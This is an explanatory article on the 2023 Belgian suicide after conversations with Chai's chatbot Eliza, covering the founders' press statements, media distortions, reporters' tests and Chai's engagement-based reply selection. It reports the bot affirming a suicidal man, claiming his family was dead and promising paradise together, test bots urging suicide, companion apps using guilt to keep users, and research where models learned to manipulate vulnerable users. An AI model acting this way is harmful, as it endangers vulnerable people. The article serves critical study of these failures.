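# William Beauchamp's press statements after the 2023 Belgian Chai chatbot suicide report

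## The death, the newspaper report and the company behind the app

William Beauchamp is the chief executive of Chai Research, a company in Palo Alto, California, that makes Chai, an app for talking to AI characters. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with one of those characters, a chatbot called Eliza. When reporters asked the company for comment, Beauchamp and his co-founder Thomas Rialan gave short answers about the death, the blame for it and the app's safety.

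### What La Libre reported

La Libre, a French-language daily, published the story on 28 March 2023 as *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*. The headline comes from the man's widow. The newspaper called her Claire and her husband Pierre because she wanted to keep their two young children out of the publicity. She also withheld the date of his death, which had happened a few weeks earlier.

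Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a researcher in the health sector. Claire said he began to worry about the climate about two years before the article. He had set aside a doctorate after a disappointing publication, and he read everything he could find on global warming until it became an obsession. He withdrew from his family and became very religious. He no longer believed that people could solve the problem and, according to Claire, placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence.

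He started talking to Eliza six weeks before his death. He told Claire it was a chatbot from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. Then he began typing more and more on his phone and laptop. She compared it to a drug in which he took refuge morning and evening.

The family found the conversations on his devices after he died, and La Libre had access to them. La Libre wrote that the bot answered every question, almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It claimed that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and promised him, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." Claire, who had also read the logs, said that at some point he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet.

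The paper also printed what it described as the last exchange between the man and the bot. The bot asked about his wish to die, including why he had not acted on it sooner. In the printed lines, it never suggested that he talk to anyone else.

Claire said that without Eliza, her husband would still be alive. La Libre reported that a psychiatrist Pierre had occasionally consulted shared her view.

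### How far the evidence goes

La Libre is a good source for what the bot wrote, since its journalists could read the logs. It is much weaker on what would have happened without the bot, because its evidence for that was the conviction of a grieving wife and the opinion of a psychiatrist whom it neither named nor quoted on the point.

Pierre was struggling before he opened the app. Claire told the paper that he had gone through a difficult period a year earlier, and that she had pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything. *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), in the Dutch-language daily De Standaard, mentions a history of psychological difficulties. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reports that Claire was worried about his state of mind before the intense conversations began.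 The chatbot could still have contributed to his death, since a man in that condition may be especially vulnerable to six weeks of agreement. But his earlier difficulties make the claim that "he would still be here" impossible to check.

Some details in the original article are also hard to reconcile. La Libre first describes Pierre's faith in AI as part of his growing despair about the climate, apparently before he used Eliza, but ends by saying he got that faith from Eliza. The last exchange refers to an earlier attempt on his own life, and Pierre's answer implies that he was thinking of Eliza at the time. That would put the attempt within the six weeks, well after his visit to the emergency department. The article doesn't follow this up.

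The most careful public doubts came from Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT who covers the influence of technology on society. VRT had known of the case for weeks before La Libre published, Verheyden wrote, and so had the magazine Knack. Before a planned interview with Claire, VRT sent background questions to the family's intermediary, an AI expert. The newsroom wanted to know whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he was taking medication that can affect behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational. The man's own case was not the point, VRT heard; the point was to discuss how to prevent another one. VRT then stayed out of the interview, and by Verheyden's account it was no longer welcome anyway. (La Libre, which did get its two hours with Claire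 and her parents, wrote that they had dodged no question.)

Verheyden complained that La Libre had published a very small part of six weeks of conversation, and that nobody could use it to prove a direct link between the chatbot and the man's suicide. He thought the extract showed, if anything, that the chatbot did not stop him.

That reading seems slightly too generous to the bot. A chatbot that promises a suicidal man a shared life in paradise and asks why he has waited is doing more than failing to stop him. Still, Verheyden was right that the claims about the bot grew stronger as the story spread. La Libre concluded that Eliza had done nothing to prevent the death. De Standaard wrote that the chatbot "seemed to encourage" Pierre's idea of sacrifice. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reported without the "seemed" that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself, citing Claire's statements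 and the logs she had supplied. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, later stated in *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* that Eliza had encouraged him to die for the health of the planet. In the published extracts, the bot goes along with him and never points him to help, but it doesn't propose the sacrifice, which by Claire's account was Pierre's idea.

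### What Chai was in early 2023

Chai presented itself as a chatbot app, not a mental health service. According to Vice, its slogan was "Chat with AI bots", and its personas, which are characters that the app's language model plays on instruction, included a "goth friend", a "possessive girlfriend" and a "rockstar boyfriend". Users could also create their own by writing the bot's opening message, facts for it to remember and a prompt to shape the conversation.

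The default bot was named Eliza, after a 1966 program by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT that repeated people's words back to them. Researchers still call the tendency to attribute a mind to such software the ELIZA effect. Vice found that a search for "Eliza" in the app brought up several user-made bots with different personalities. Neither Vice nor La Libre specifies which Eliza Pierre was talking to.

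Chai's figures for the app's size differ. Beauchamp told Vice that it had 5 million users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a company paper that lists Beauchamp and Rialan among its authors, refers to "millions of daily users". Yet its appendix counts 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, excluding only those in which the user never replied. That is less than one conversation per user if millions of people used the app each day. Either the app grew several times over in the next five months or the word "daily" was imprecise.

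The appendix also gives some idea of how unusual Pierre's habit was. Half of those conversations ended within ten messages, but 1.2 per cent, or roughly 6,400, went past 500 messages, and 0.1 per cent went past 5,000.

Chai made its money from users who wanted to send more than the 70 free messages it allowed each day. De Standaard found that once they reached the limit, the app pushed them constantly to subscribe for 14 euros a month. Someone who never paid could send at most 2,940 messages in six weeks. La Libre does not mention whether Pierre had a subscription, but Claire's description of him typing at all hours suggests that he would have run out of free messages. De Standaard reported that the company had only a handful of employees.

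### From GPT-J to Eliza

That small team built its language model from GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021 for anyone to download. GPT-J has about six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and by itself it only continues a text with likely next words. InfoQ (2021) reported the group's reasons for the release. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI argued that models of this kind were too simple in principle for anyone to keep them from bad actors, and that an open release would let researchers without much money work on safety. Running GPT-J took only a bit more than 12 gigabytes of memory.

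The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, is blunt about products like Chai. It describes GPT-J as "not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", warns that it may produce harmful text, and recommends that a human curate or filter the output. (The page mentions ChatGPT, so at least some of its wording is later than November 2022, and Chai may have picked the model before anybody wrote it.)

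Chai's model had been fine-tuned, meaning it was trained further on chosen text. Irvine and colleagues describe their chatbot as GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made the replies bland. A footnote in their paper points to Hakurei's *lit-6B*, a version of GPT-J that somebody outside the company had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Elsewhere they call the chatbot "our own fine-tuned GPT-J", so it isn't clear how much of the tuning Chai did itself. Beauchamp described it differently to Vice, as a model trained on the "largest conversational dataset in the world". The two accounts may be compatible, since the company did use 50 million partial conversations to train a reward model, a second model that picks the candidate reply most likely to keep the user engaged. Chai was also testing several versions on its users, and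 nobody has published which one Pierre used.

Irvine and colleagues distinguish the persona from the model. They define a character as the chatbot with a prompt to respond as a particular person in a particular setting, so the possessive girlfriend and the goth friend could be the same model with different instructions.

### Who was answerable

When a reply in such a system does harm, at least three parties had a hand in it, and people blamed all of them.

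Critics complained that EleutherAI had made a powerful text generator with no safety training available to everyone. One commenter on *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a forum post that translated De Standaard's article, wrote that EleutherAI had "spilled blood" and owed the public an explanation. Another blamed both EleutherAI and Chai for leaving out the safety mechanisms that ChatGPT had. The obvious defence is that GPT-J as released was not a companion, or even much of a chatbot, and that somebody else had to turn it into one and offer it to lonely people.

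Chai chose the model, made it more engaging, ran the service and charged for it. Only Chai could have added a filter or a helpline number to Pierre's conversations with the model. Rialan himself told Vice not to blame EleutherAI's model.

Of those who might be responsible, the person who wrote the bot's persona is the least familiar, and the one who interested Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI expert who had put La Libre in touch with the family. Lovens (2023) interviewed her for the same day's paper in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. De Ketelaere had noticed exclamation marks and phrases like "Oh, God no…" in Eliza's replies and concluded that a person was having fun with Pierre through the bot. She then learned that bot creators on the platform could not type replies live, but she said they could load snippets of human dialogue and make a bot jealous,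 naive or controlling.

Her evidence for manipulation is weak, because a model fine-tuned on novels will produce exclamations and declarations of love without anyone steering it to. She had a stronger case that a persona's author can push a bot towards jealousy, and that the chat should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up. If his Eliza was the default one, Chai presumably wrote the persona, so no outside hobbyist would share the blame.

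Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, raised the same question in more general terms. He had spoken with the family the week before the story came out. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) quoted a press release in which Michel called it essential to identify "the nature of the responsibilities" that may have led to such an event, and insisted that no technology lets "content publishers" escape their own. That term is slightly odd here, because EleutherAI published a model, Chai published an app and a user may have published a character, but software produced the sentences that Pierre read. Michel also set up a working group to propose changes to the AI Act, then the European Union's draft law on artificial intelligence, with the aim of raising the risk level of certain applications. De Ketelaere wanted chatbots in the Act's "high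 risk" or "unacceptable" category.

The Brussels Times quoted Michel at greater length, and the only product he named in those remarks was ChatGPT, which had nothing to do with the case. Early reports also wrongly linked the chatbot to ChatGPT. La Libre's main article describes Eliza, in English translation, as a chatbot "using ChatGPT technology", although the newspaper's interview with De Ketelaere correctly names GPT-J. The Brussels Times stated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had developed the technology, and corrected the error on 29 March.

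The Brussels Times corrected its article inconsistently. An archived copy is still headlined *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), although its text already names GPT-J and EleutherAI. Michel's quotation also differs between the versions. In the archived copy he speaks of the endless possibilities of ChatGPT and the dangers of its use, as though it were the product involved. In the corrected article he mentions ChatGPT only as having introduced the public to AI.

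For a few days, some readers had reason to blame a company that had no part in building Eliza. The mistaken label persists in OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents. Its summary correctly gives the model as GPT-J, but the entry classifies the system as a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". The AI Incident Database lists Chai as both developer and deployer and omits EleutherAI.

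## What Beauchamp and his co-founder said, and how the press repeated it

Beauchamp and Rialan answered at least four outlets about the death: De Standaard, La Libre, Vice and Business Insider. Their comments are few, and all date from late March and early April 2023. Rialan's comment on EleutherAI was one sentence long, and within days other outlets had turned it into a denial that AI was to blame at all.

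### The statements in order

The press contacted Rialan, the co-founder, before Beauchamp. De Standaard's reporters had made their own bot on Chai and posed as a depressed user, and the bot had urged them to kill themselves. The newspaper wrote that they sent Rialan a screenshot "at the end of last week". Its article mentions La Libre's story of Tuesday 28 March, so the screenshot probably reached him between the 23rd and the 26th, before La Libre published its story.

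Rialan replied that the bots were "meant to be friends", that the intent was never to harm people, and that "a very small team" was working hard to make the app safe for everyone. A few days later he sent back a screenshot, which De Standaard presented as his proof that "since Monday" the bots had been showing a warning and a call to contact an aid organisation when suicide came up.

These may not be Rialan's exact words. He presumably wrote in English, De Standaard printed his words in Dutch, and the English versions are translations from the Dutch. The machine translation in the AI Incident Database has "the intent was never to harm people", while the forum post *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* has "it was never our intention to hurt people". The first sounds a little evasive and the second doesn't, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact wording of either. The forum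 version also omits "since Monday" and says only that the bots "now" give a warning.

On 28 March La Libre ran the reaction of "the founder of the chatbot Eliza" as a separate article next to its interview with Claire. Belga News Agency, reporting in English, quoted him as telling the newspaper that his team was "working to improve the safety of the AI". It called him the "Silicon Valley-based founder" but didn't name him. He was most likely Beauchamp, whom Chai Research (2023) had described as "Founder and CEO" in a press release two weeks earlier, but Rialan was also a founder. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* attributed the comments to the company and quoted its new message: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

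The fullest comments appeared on 30 March in Chloe Xiang's article for Motherboard, the technology section of Vice. They are also the only ones from that week that English readers have without a detour through Dutch or French. (Vice spells the co-founder's name "Rianlan", and so do the outlets that copied from it.)

Beauchamp told Vice that "the second we heard about this", the company "worked around the clock" to build a safety feature. He said that when anyone discussed something that might not be safe, Chai would show a helpful text underneath, "in the exact same way that Twitter or Instagram does". He sent Vice a picture of the feature, in which a user asks a persona called Emiko what she thinks of suicide and she answers, "It's pretty bad if you ask me", with a suicide hotline included.

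He also said that with millions of users, "you see the entire spectrum of human behavior". He said the company was doing its best to "minimize harm" and "maximize what users get from the app", which he described as "this model that they can love". Some users asked to marry the AI, he said, "and then it's a tragedy if you hear people experiencing something bad."

Rialan said it "wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for this tragic story", because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the result of Chai's own efforts.

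In early April the two founders also sent Business Insider a joint written statement, and left some of its questions unanswered.

### When the crisis message went live

If Rialan's "Monday" was 27 March, Chai had its crisis message running the day before La Libre's story came out. Other accounts differ slightly on the timing. Belga wrote that people who express suicidal thoughts "now receive" a message, and The Markup described the platform as sending one "from now on". Inquirer Technology's *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* described the warning as still to come, but the article also wrongly credits GPT-J to Joseph Weizenbaum, so its tense is probably not reliable evidence of the timing. Beauchamp mixed present and future when he told Vice that "now" the company was "gonna be serving" the text.

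Most of this looks like loose paraphrase. Some users may also in fact have seen the message later than others, since Chai routinely ran different versions of its chatbot on different users. But Rialan's date has weak support, because it depends on his own screenshot and on two words in one of the two translations.

The order of events matters more than the exact day, and accounts of it differ. Landymore wrote in the Futurism article *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* that Chai moved to add the message "in the wake of the news". According to Rialan, Chai added it before the news came out but after reporters had started asking questions.

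That makes Beauchamp's phrase "the second we heard about this" harder to interpret. Vice added the word "suicide" in square brackets after the phrase to specify what "this" meant.

If Vice was right that Beauchamp meant Pierre's death, none of the outlets reported when Chai learned of it. Verheyden wrote in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* that some Belgian journalists had known for weeks. VRT's questions to the family's intermediary included some about the company behind the chatbot, but Verheyden did not mention anyone contacting Chai. A weekend of hard work and a Monday release would fit Beauchamp's description very well if the founders first heard of the death when a reporter asked them for comment in the days before La Libre published, but not if they heard earlier.

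He could also have meant discovering more generally that a Chai bot would urge someone to die. De Standaard had sent Rialan a screenshot of a bot doing this at the end of the previous week. In that case, the newspaper's test prompted the work, and the company may have learned of the death at the same time or later. De Standaard did not report whether it told Rialan about Pierre when it sent the screenshot. The company could have learned of both within a day, and no published account gives separate times for them.

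On either reading, Beauchamp measured Chai's response time from when somebody outside the company raised the alarm. Pierre had talked about suicide on Chai's service when, judging by De Standaard's test, the app did nothing in response to the subject. Neither founder told these reporters that Chai had noticed a problem by itself.

### How the founders treated responsibility

Beauchamp defended Chai mainly by pointing to how quickly it responded, and that deserves some credit. A company that has just learned of a death should act within days, and Chai seems to have done so. But if a very small team could build the feature in a few days, it could have built it earlier. De Standaard noted that most social networks already pointed users to a specialised service, and Verheyden wrote that people had been complaining for some time that chatbots lacked such a guardrail. The quick fix shows how Chai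 behaved once it was under scrutiny, but doesn't explain why the message was missing during Pierre's six weeks.

The comparison with Twitter and Instagram has a similar problem. It describes the format fairly, since a short text with a helpline is a normal first measure. But on those platforms the notice mostly accompanies things people have written, whereas Chai's own software writes half of every conversation. A notice under the bot's reply may tell the user where to find help, but it doesn't change the reply.

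The Blaze, not Beauchamp, described the feature as a way to prevent the bot from recommending suicide. That would have been a much bigger promise than the one Vice quoted, because Chai would have had to change or block what the model wrote.

When Beauchamp referred to "millions of users", he seems to have meant that a company of that size will have every kind of user, including some in serious trouble. That's true, and it also means that Chai should have expected users like Pierre. If five million people can talk to a bot about anything at any hour, some of them will talk about killing themselves, and the company can plan for that without knowing who they are.

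Rialan described a "very small team", but Chai's press release of 13 March advertised more than 500 million messages a month, or roughly 17 million a day. So few employees could not have read more than a small fraction of them, so any protection had to be automatic. The two founders' remarks sound like mitigating circumstances when read separately, but together they describe a company that took on far more conversations than its staff could watch before it had an automatic response to the most predictable emergency.

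One reader of De Standaard's article was unwilling to accept the small team as an excuse. In a comment under *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, this reader set Rialan's assurance about safety beside Chai's LinkedIn profile, which listed the "top two reasons you won't like us". The second was "Move fast and break stuff, we write code not papers". The first compared "AI safety" with "Chai" using two symbols that are missing from the comment. AI Time Journal's *Chai Research Corp*, an undated company listing, has the same text with question marks in their place. The exact joke is lost, but it's hard to imagine that it favoured safety. The list was recruitment humour and proves nothing about how the engineers worked, though it does make Rialan's assurance less persuasive.

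When Beauchamp spoke about love in the Vice interview, he described very strong relationships as something users get from the product, and the tragedy as a bad thing that happens to some of the same people. The two are harder to separate in La Libre's account of Pierre, where the bot talked of love and Pierre offered to sacrifice himself during the same six weeks of conversation. If the bot contributed to his death, it probably did so largely through his attachment to it.

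Chai had openly marketed that attachment. The press release invited the public to build AI friends and mentors that would be as clever as an eight-year-old and have "the personality of a best friend". De Standaard gave the app's slogan as "Chat with AI friends", while Vice's version said "AI bots". So Rialan was accurate when he told De Standaard that the bots were meant to be friends. But that is a weak defence, because friendship is what makes a person confide in a bot, and a bot with an eight-year-old's intelligence is a poor confidant for a suicidal adult.

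By contrast, Rialan's sentence about EleutherAI was candid. He could easily have blamed the open model, which many readers already suspected and whose makers had no part in running the app. Instead, he cleared EleutherAI on the grounds that Chai itself had made the model more emotional and more engaging.

Rialan may even have taken too much credit. His phrase "all the optimisation" is hard to reconcile with lit-6B, the ready-tuned version of GPT-J that Irvine and colleagues cite in a footnote. He accepted that Chai had shaped the model's character. In the remarks Vice quoted, he did not say that this character had contributed to Pierre's death or that Chai was to blame for it, though a reader could infer this from his words.

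In the published quotations, neither founder says which Eliza Pierre had talked to, who wrote the persona, or whether anyone at Chai had looked at his conversations. Neither mentions testing how the model answered suicidal users before releasing it to the public. De Ketelaere had complained about this lack of testing in La Libre on 28 March. She told Lovens that makers of a new medical treatment have to test it for side effects before they sell it, and that chatbot companies were doing "the exact opposite". The founders may have covered some of this in remarks that reporters didn't print.

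### How Rialan's sentence changed

People magazine asked Chai for comment and got no immediate reply. Like most outlets that picked up the story in English, it relied on Vice's report. As these outlets repeated Rialan's sentence, they dropped first the reason he gave, then the sentence's object, and finally the attribution to him.

*People* magazine named the right man, using Vice's misspelling of his name, but reported him as saying that it wouldn't be accurate to blame "the AI model". On 3 April, the Russian state broadcaster RT attributed the remark to Beauchamp in *Widow blames chatbot for husband’s suicide* (2023) and made it about the AI in general. The Deep Dive's *Popular AI Chatbot Convinces Man to Commit Suicide Over Climate Change Worries* also attributed the remark to Beauchamp, along with a new reason.

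| Outlet | Speaker | What one should not blame | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | Rialan | EleutherAI's model | Chai did the tuning that made it emotional, fun and engaging |
| People | Rialan | The AI model | None |
| RT | Beauchamp | The AI | None |
| The Deep Dive | Beauchamp | AI | Eliza had a crisis-intervention module |

People did the most damage by cutting EleutherAI's name from the quote, though the cut looks harmless. Vice's readers knew that "EleutherAI's model" meant the base model that Chai had then reworked. Without the name, "the AI model" can only mean the chatbot Pierre talked to. Rialan had shifted attention from the supplier to his own company, but in People he appears to be defending his product.

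RT's version is even less accurate. It attributed the quotation "it wouldn't be accurate" to Beauchamp, but in Vice's article the other founder said those words. RT then reported Beauchamp as adding that Eliza "nevertheless" had a "beefed-up" crisis module, which suggests that a weaker one had existed before. Vice's phrase "updated crisis intervention feature" may have caused the misunderstanding, but Beauchamp described a new feature, and De Standaard had found no warning of any kind.

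RT used "nevertheless" to connect Beauchamp's claim that AI wasn't to blame with Chai's crisis feature. The Deep Dive presented the feature as his reason for the claim. In its account, he argued that AI shouldn't be blamed since Eliza was, "after all", equipped with a crisis module. But Chai built the feature after Pierre had died, so it couldn't have been a reason why the bot was innocent.

This led to a worse error about who received the suicide methods. Vice's reporters had tested the app by asking it for suicide methods, and it provided them. RT wrote that the bot offered the methods to "the despondent user", without making clear that this user was a journalist. The Deep Dive called the user the "depressed father of two", which would mean that Eliza gave Pierre a list of ways to die. Neither La Libre's published extracts nor Vice's report supports that.

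The Deep Dive named La Libre and Motherboard as its sources. But it shares wording with RT in several places, including a shortened quotation from Beauchamp and Eliza's name in capitals, so one outlet probably worked from the other's article. RT's text is closer to Vice's than The Deep Dive's is.

Other outlets left the sentence out. Fox News repeated Beauchamp's remarks on the safety feature almost word for word, changing "gonna" to "going to", and did not mention EleutherAI. Inquirer USA's *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband's Suicide* stated that EleutherAI had "created the app's bots", roughly the idea Rialan had tried to correct. It also altered Beauchamp's quoted words, changing "we're gonna be serving" a helpful text to "we would serve" one.

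Other outlets also shortened Beauchamp's own statement. Vice reported that he was working both to minimise harm and to maximise what users get from a model "that they can love". RT and The Deep Dive ended the sentence after "minimize harm". People magazine kept the part about maximising but left out the reference to love. The following year, Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, recalled the case in a commentary on a lawsuit against Character.AI, a competing chatbot company. He quoted only the part in which Chai told the media it was "working our hardest to minimise harm".

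## What tests of the app and Chai's own experiment show

Reporters from three newsrooms tested Chai in late March and early April 2023, one team before the crisis message went live and two after Chai had announced it. Their tests help readers judge Beauchamp's safety feature. Also in March, Chai's founders and their colleagues published an experiment on how to keep users talking, which helps readers judge Rialan's remark that Chai had tuned its model to be "emotional, fun and engaging".

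### Three newspaper tests

De Standaard's reporters tested the app with a persona they had made, called Shirley. It tried a few times to cheer them up before it urged suicide, and in the printed excerpt it raised the subject before the reporter did. No warning appeared then or in their earlier conversations about suicide. The newspaper did not print the personality it had given Shirley, so readers can't tell how much that personality influenced the replies.

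The same reporters noticed that the app filtered sexually explicit content unless the user turned the filter off. So Chai already had some way to screen conversations by subject, but had not used it for suicide.

Vice tested the app after Beauchamp had sent over his picture of the new feature, and the chatbot still gave harmful information about suicide. The article says near the top that the bot needed "very little prompting", and further down that the reporters had "explicitly prompted" it. Both can be true if one direct request was enough. In that case, the test shows how the bot responds to users who ask directly, and it isn't clear whether Pierre ever did. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven whom Vice quotes from the newspaper Le Soir, said the man's conversations led to "concrete exchanges on the nature and modalities of suicide", but did not specify who had started them.

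Vice's test shows that the model would still write harmful answers. It doesn't show whether the new feature was working, because Vice doesn't mention whether the helpline text appeared beneath those answers.

Business Insider tested the warning feature twice and reported on 4 April that a warning appeared for about one in three prompts about suicide. That is a poor result for something the company had worked on around the clock, but the number is very rough. If the reporters had sent six prompts and seen two warnings, for example, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent.

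If each mention of suicide had an independent one-in-three chance of triggering the message, a user who mentioned it five times would have an 87 per cent chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of seeing the message at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because a detector that misses a phrase once is likely to miss it again, and people in distress often hint at suicide instead of mentioning it directly.

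A small test can prove that harmful replies were possible, because one such reply is enough. But the reporters went looking for harmful replies and chose what to type, so their tests can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users saw them. That would take a fair sample of real conversations, which Chai had but the newspapers didn't.

Research on other apps gives a partial idea of how often Chai users might be in crisis. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues examined real conversations with two companion chatbots and found mental health crises in a "non-negligible minority" of them. If the rate on Chai were a purely hypothetical one in a thousand, the app would have had about 530 such conversations on the one day in October 2022 for which Chai published a count.

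### Why the notice leaves the reply unchanged

The chatbot's reply and the crisis message come from separate parts of the app. The language model generates each reply from the persona's instructions and the recent conversation. Other software, which the founders did not describe to reporters, checks for talk of suicide and makes the app display a helpline text underneath. A user could therefore see a harmful reply and a helpline number together, and the same model with the same persona would generate the next reply.

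A notice still has some value, because it works even when the model gives a bad reply, and some people will call the number. But a man who had confided in Eliza for six weeks might well give more weight to its words than to the company's standard text below them.

Chai would have had to block the reply, rewrite it or pick a different one to change what the user read. The last option should have been fairly easy to add, because the company had already built a system that wrote several replies to each message and kept only one.

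### How Chai chose among replies

Irvine and colleagues describe that system in their March 2023 paper. They had a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and needed examples of engaging replies. Paying people to judge replies would have been slow and expensive, so they used what users did next as a proxy for those judgements.

In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it. In a conversation with ten replies from the bot, the first nine get the label 1 and the last gets a 0 because the user didn't answer it. A stricter version requires at least two more messages from the user. Another treats a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button to get a new one.

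The company trained a reward model on these labels. Its standard version was a small one, based on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as GPT-J. It takes a candidate reply and the conversation so far, usually cut to the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and estimates the probability that the reply deserves a 1:

R(reply) = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far)

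When a user sends a message, the chatbot model generates four different replies, the reward model scores each, and the app sends only the one with the highest score.

This example, including the replies and scores, is invented. A user writes that it's late and time for bed, and the model produces four candidate replies.

| Candidate reply (invented) | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Good night, sleep well. | 0.38 |
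| What was the best part of your day? | 0.74 |
| Already? I'll be so lonely without you. | 0.81 |
| OK. | 0.22 |

The app would send the third reply. The method favours a clingy reply only if the reward model has learned from past conversations that people keep typing after replies like it. But "Good night" is at a disadvantage, because users tend to leave after it and the label counts leaving as a failure.

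The same problem is more serious in a crisis. If a reply persuades a suicidal user to close the app and call a friend, the conversation ends and the reply gets a 0, the same label it would get if the user had left out of boredom.

Companion apps sometimes answer a goodbye much as the third candidate does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a working paper co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, covers six apps, including Chai. The researchers had an AI model play the user, say goodbye and collect 200 replies from each app. They found six manipulative tactics, among them implying that the user's departure would hurt the bot and carrying on as though nobody had said goodbye. Harvard University's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that such tactics sometimes increased users' activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. A company that rewards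 continued conversation could therefore end up with these tactics, although this doesn't prove that Chai's reward model produced any.

### What the live comparison measured

Irvine and colleagues tested the reward models on Chai's own users. They gave one group the chatbot with a reward model and another group the same chatbot without one, then compared how long people talked. For the more promising versions, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. In their summary, they report conversations up to 70 per cent longer and an increase in retention of more than 30 per cent.

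Those two figures don't belong to the same test. The retention figure comes from a thirty-day comparison of three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

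The model that lengthened conversations most had the lowest retention of the three. Avoiding replies that users rejected seems to have mattered more for retention than lengthening each conversation, so the paper's claim that longer conversations "translate" into retention is too simple. The changes are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would raise that to 13.

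The 70 per cent figure is harder to trace. The highest gains in the written results are 51 per cent for a reward model alone and 54 per cent for one combined with a different chatbot. Drawing 16 replies instead of four made conversations a further 13.6 per cent longer, which might account for the rest, but the error margin for that figure is a placeholder "X". The paper reads like a draft, with several such gaps and a note to add an explanation later. The basic finding is still believable because the gains were large and appeared in test after test.

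The company calculated conversation length only from conversations of at most 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have skewed the average. That is statistically reasonable, but it leaves the longest conversations out of the main measure of how users responded, which matters for a case like Pierre's.

### How this fits the founders' account

The experiment strongly supports "engaging", one of Rialan's three adjectives, because Chai deliberately tuned for engagement, measured it and succeeded. "Fun" fits the choice of novels over duller conversational data. The paper has no measure of how "emotional" the replies were, so Rialan's remark is better evidence on that point than his company's research.

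Chai's experiment also did not measure harm. Irvine and colleagues tracked conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention. These measures related to only one of Beauchamp's two stated aims, maximising what users get from the app. Chai may have worked on safety elsewhere, but a reward model chosen by these measures could have made harmful replies more common without anyone noticing.

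The founders also told Vice that Chai used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual form of that method, a company trains a reward model and then adjusts the chatbot model until it produces high-scoring replies on its own. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model but did not change the chatbot's parameters, and they describe their work as "first steps" towards doing so. Either the founders were using the term loosely, or Chai had gone further by the end of March than its paper shows.

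The difference limits how much this particular tuning could have done. Picking from four replies can only bring out kinds of reply the model would sometimes have written anyway, and it can make them at most about four times as common, a limit that retraining doesn't have. If the model writes a certain kind of reply once in a hundred tries, that kind will be among the four candidates slightly less than 4 per cent of the time.

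Nobody outside Chai can tell whether a reward model chose the replies Pierre received, because the version of the chatbot he used is unknown. Eliza's declarations of love could also have come from the novels, the persona or his own messages. Choosing replies with a reward model might even have protected some users. Most people would presumably quit or ask for another reply if a chatbot told them to die, so the model would learn to score such replies low. The concern is about the few users who would keep chatting after such a reply.

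### Later research on engagement and crisis replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined that worry in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, citing Irvine and colleagues as an example of the commercial interest in such training. They trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users, some of whom approved when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged the habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show the problem. The experiment used simulated users and a retrained model, so it shows how Chai's approach could go wrong but is not evidence that it did.

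More recent work with a method much closer to Chai's suggests that the choice of goal matters a great deal. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) also generated several replies and sent the one with the best predicted effect on the user, for a mental health chatbot called Ash. When they selected only for replies that users would agree with, predicted retention rose almost as much as with their best balanced mixture of 26 signals. Signs of distress fell too, but the simulated users were also writing shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

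The mixture avoided this in simulation. The company then trained a model on the mixture's choices and gave it to about 6,700 real users for three weeks. Retention after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher than in a comparison group, and users expressed more insight and positive feeling. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker. They did not test the agreement-only version on real users because they thought it too risky. Still, the result suggests that tuning for retention does not always harm people.

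Meta's engineers were wary of Chai's signal for another reason. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), they trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found the predictions too easy to exploit as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose replies for training.

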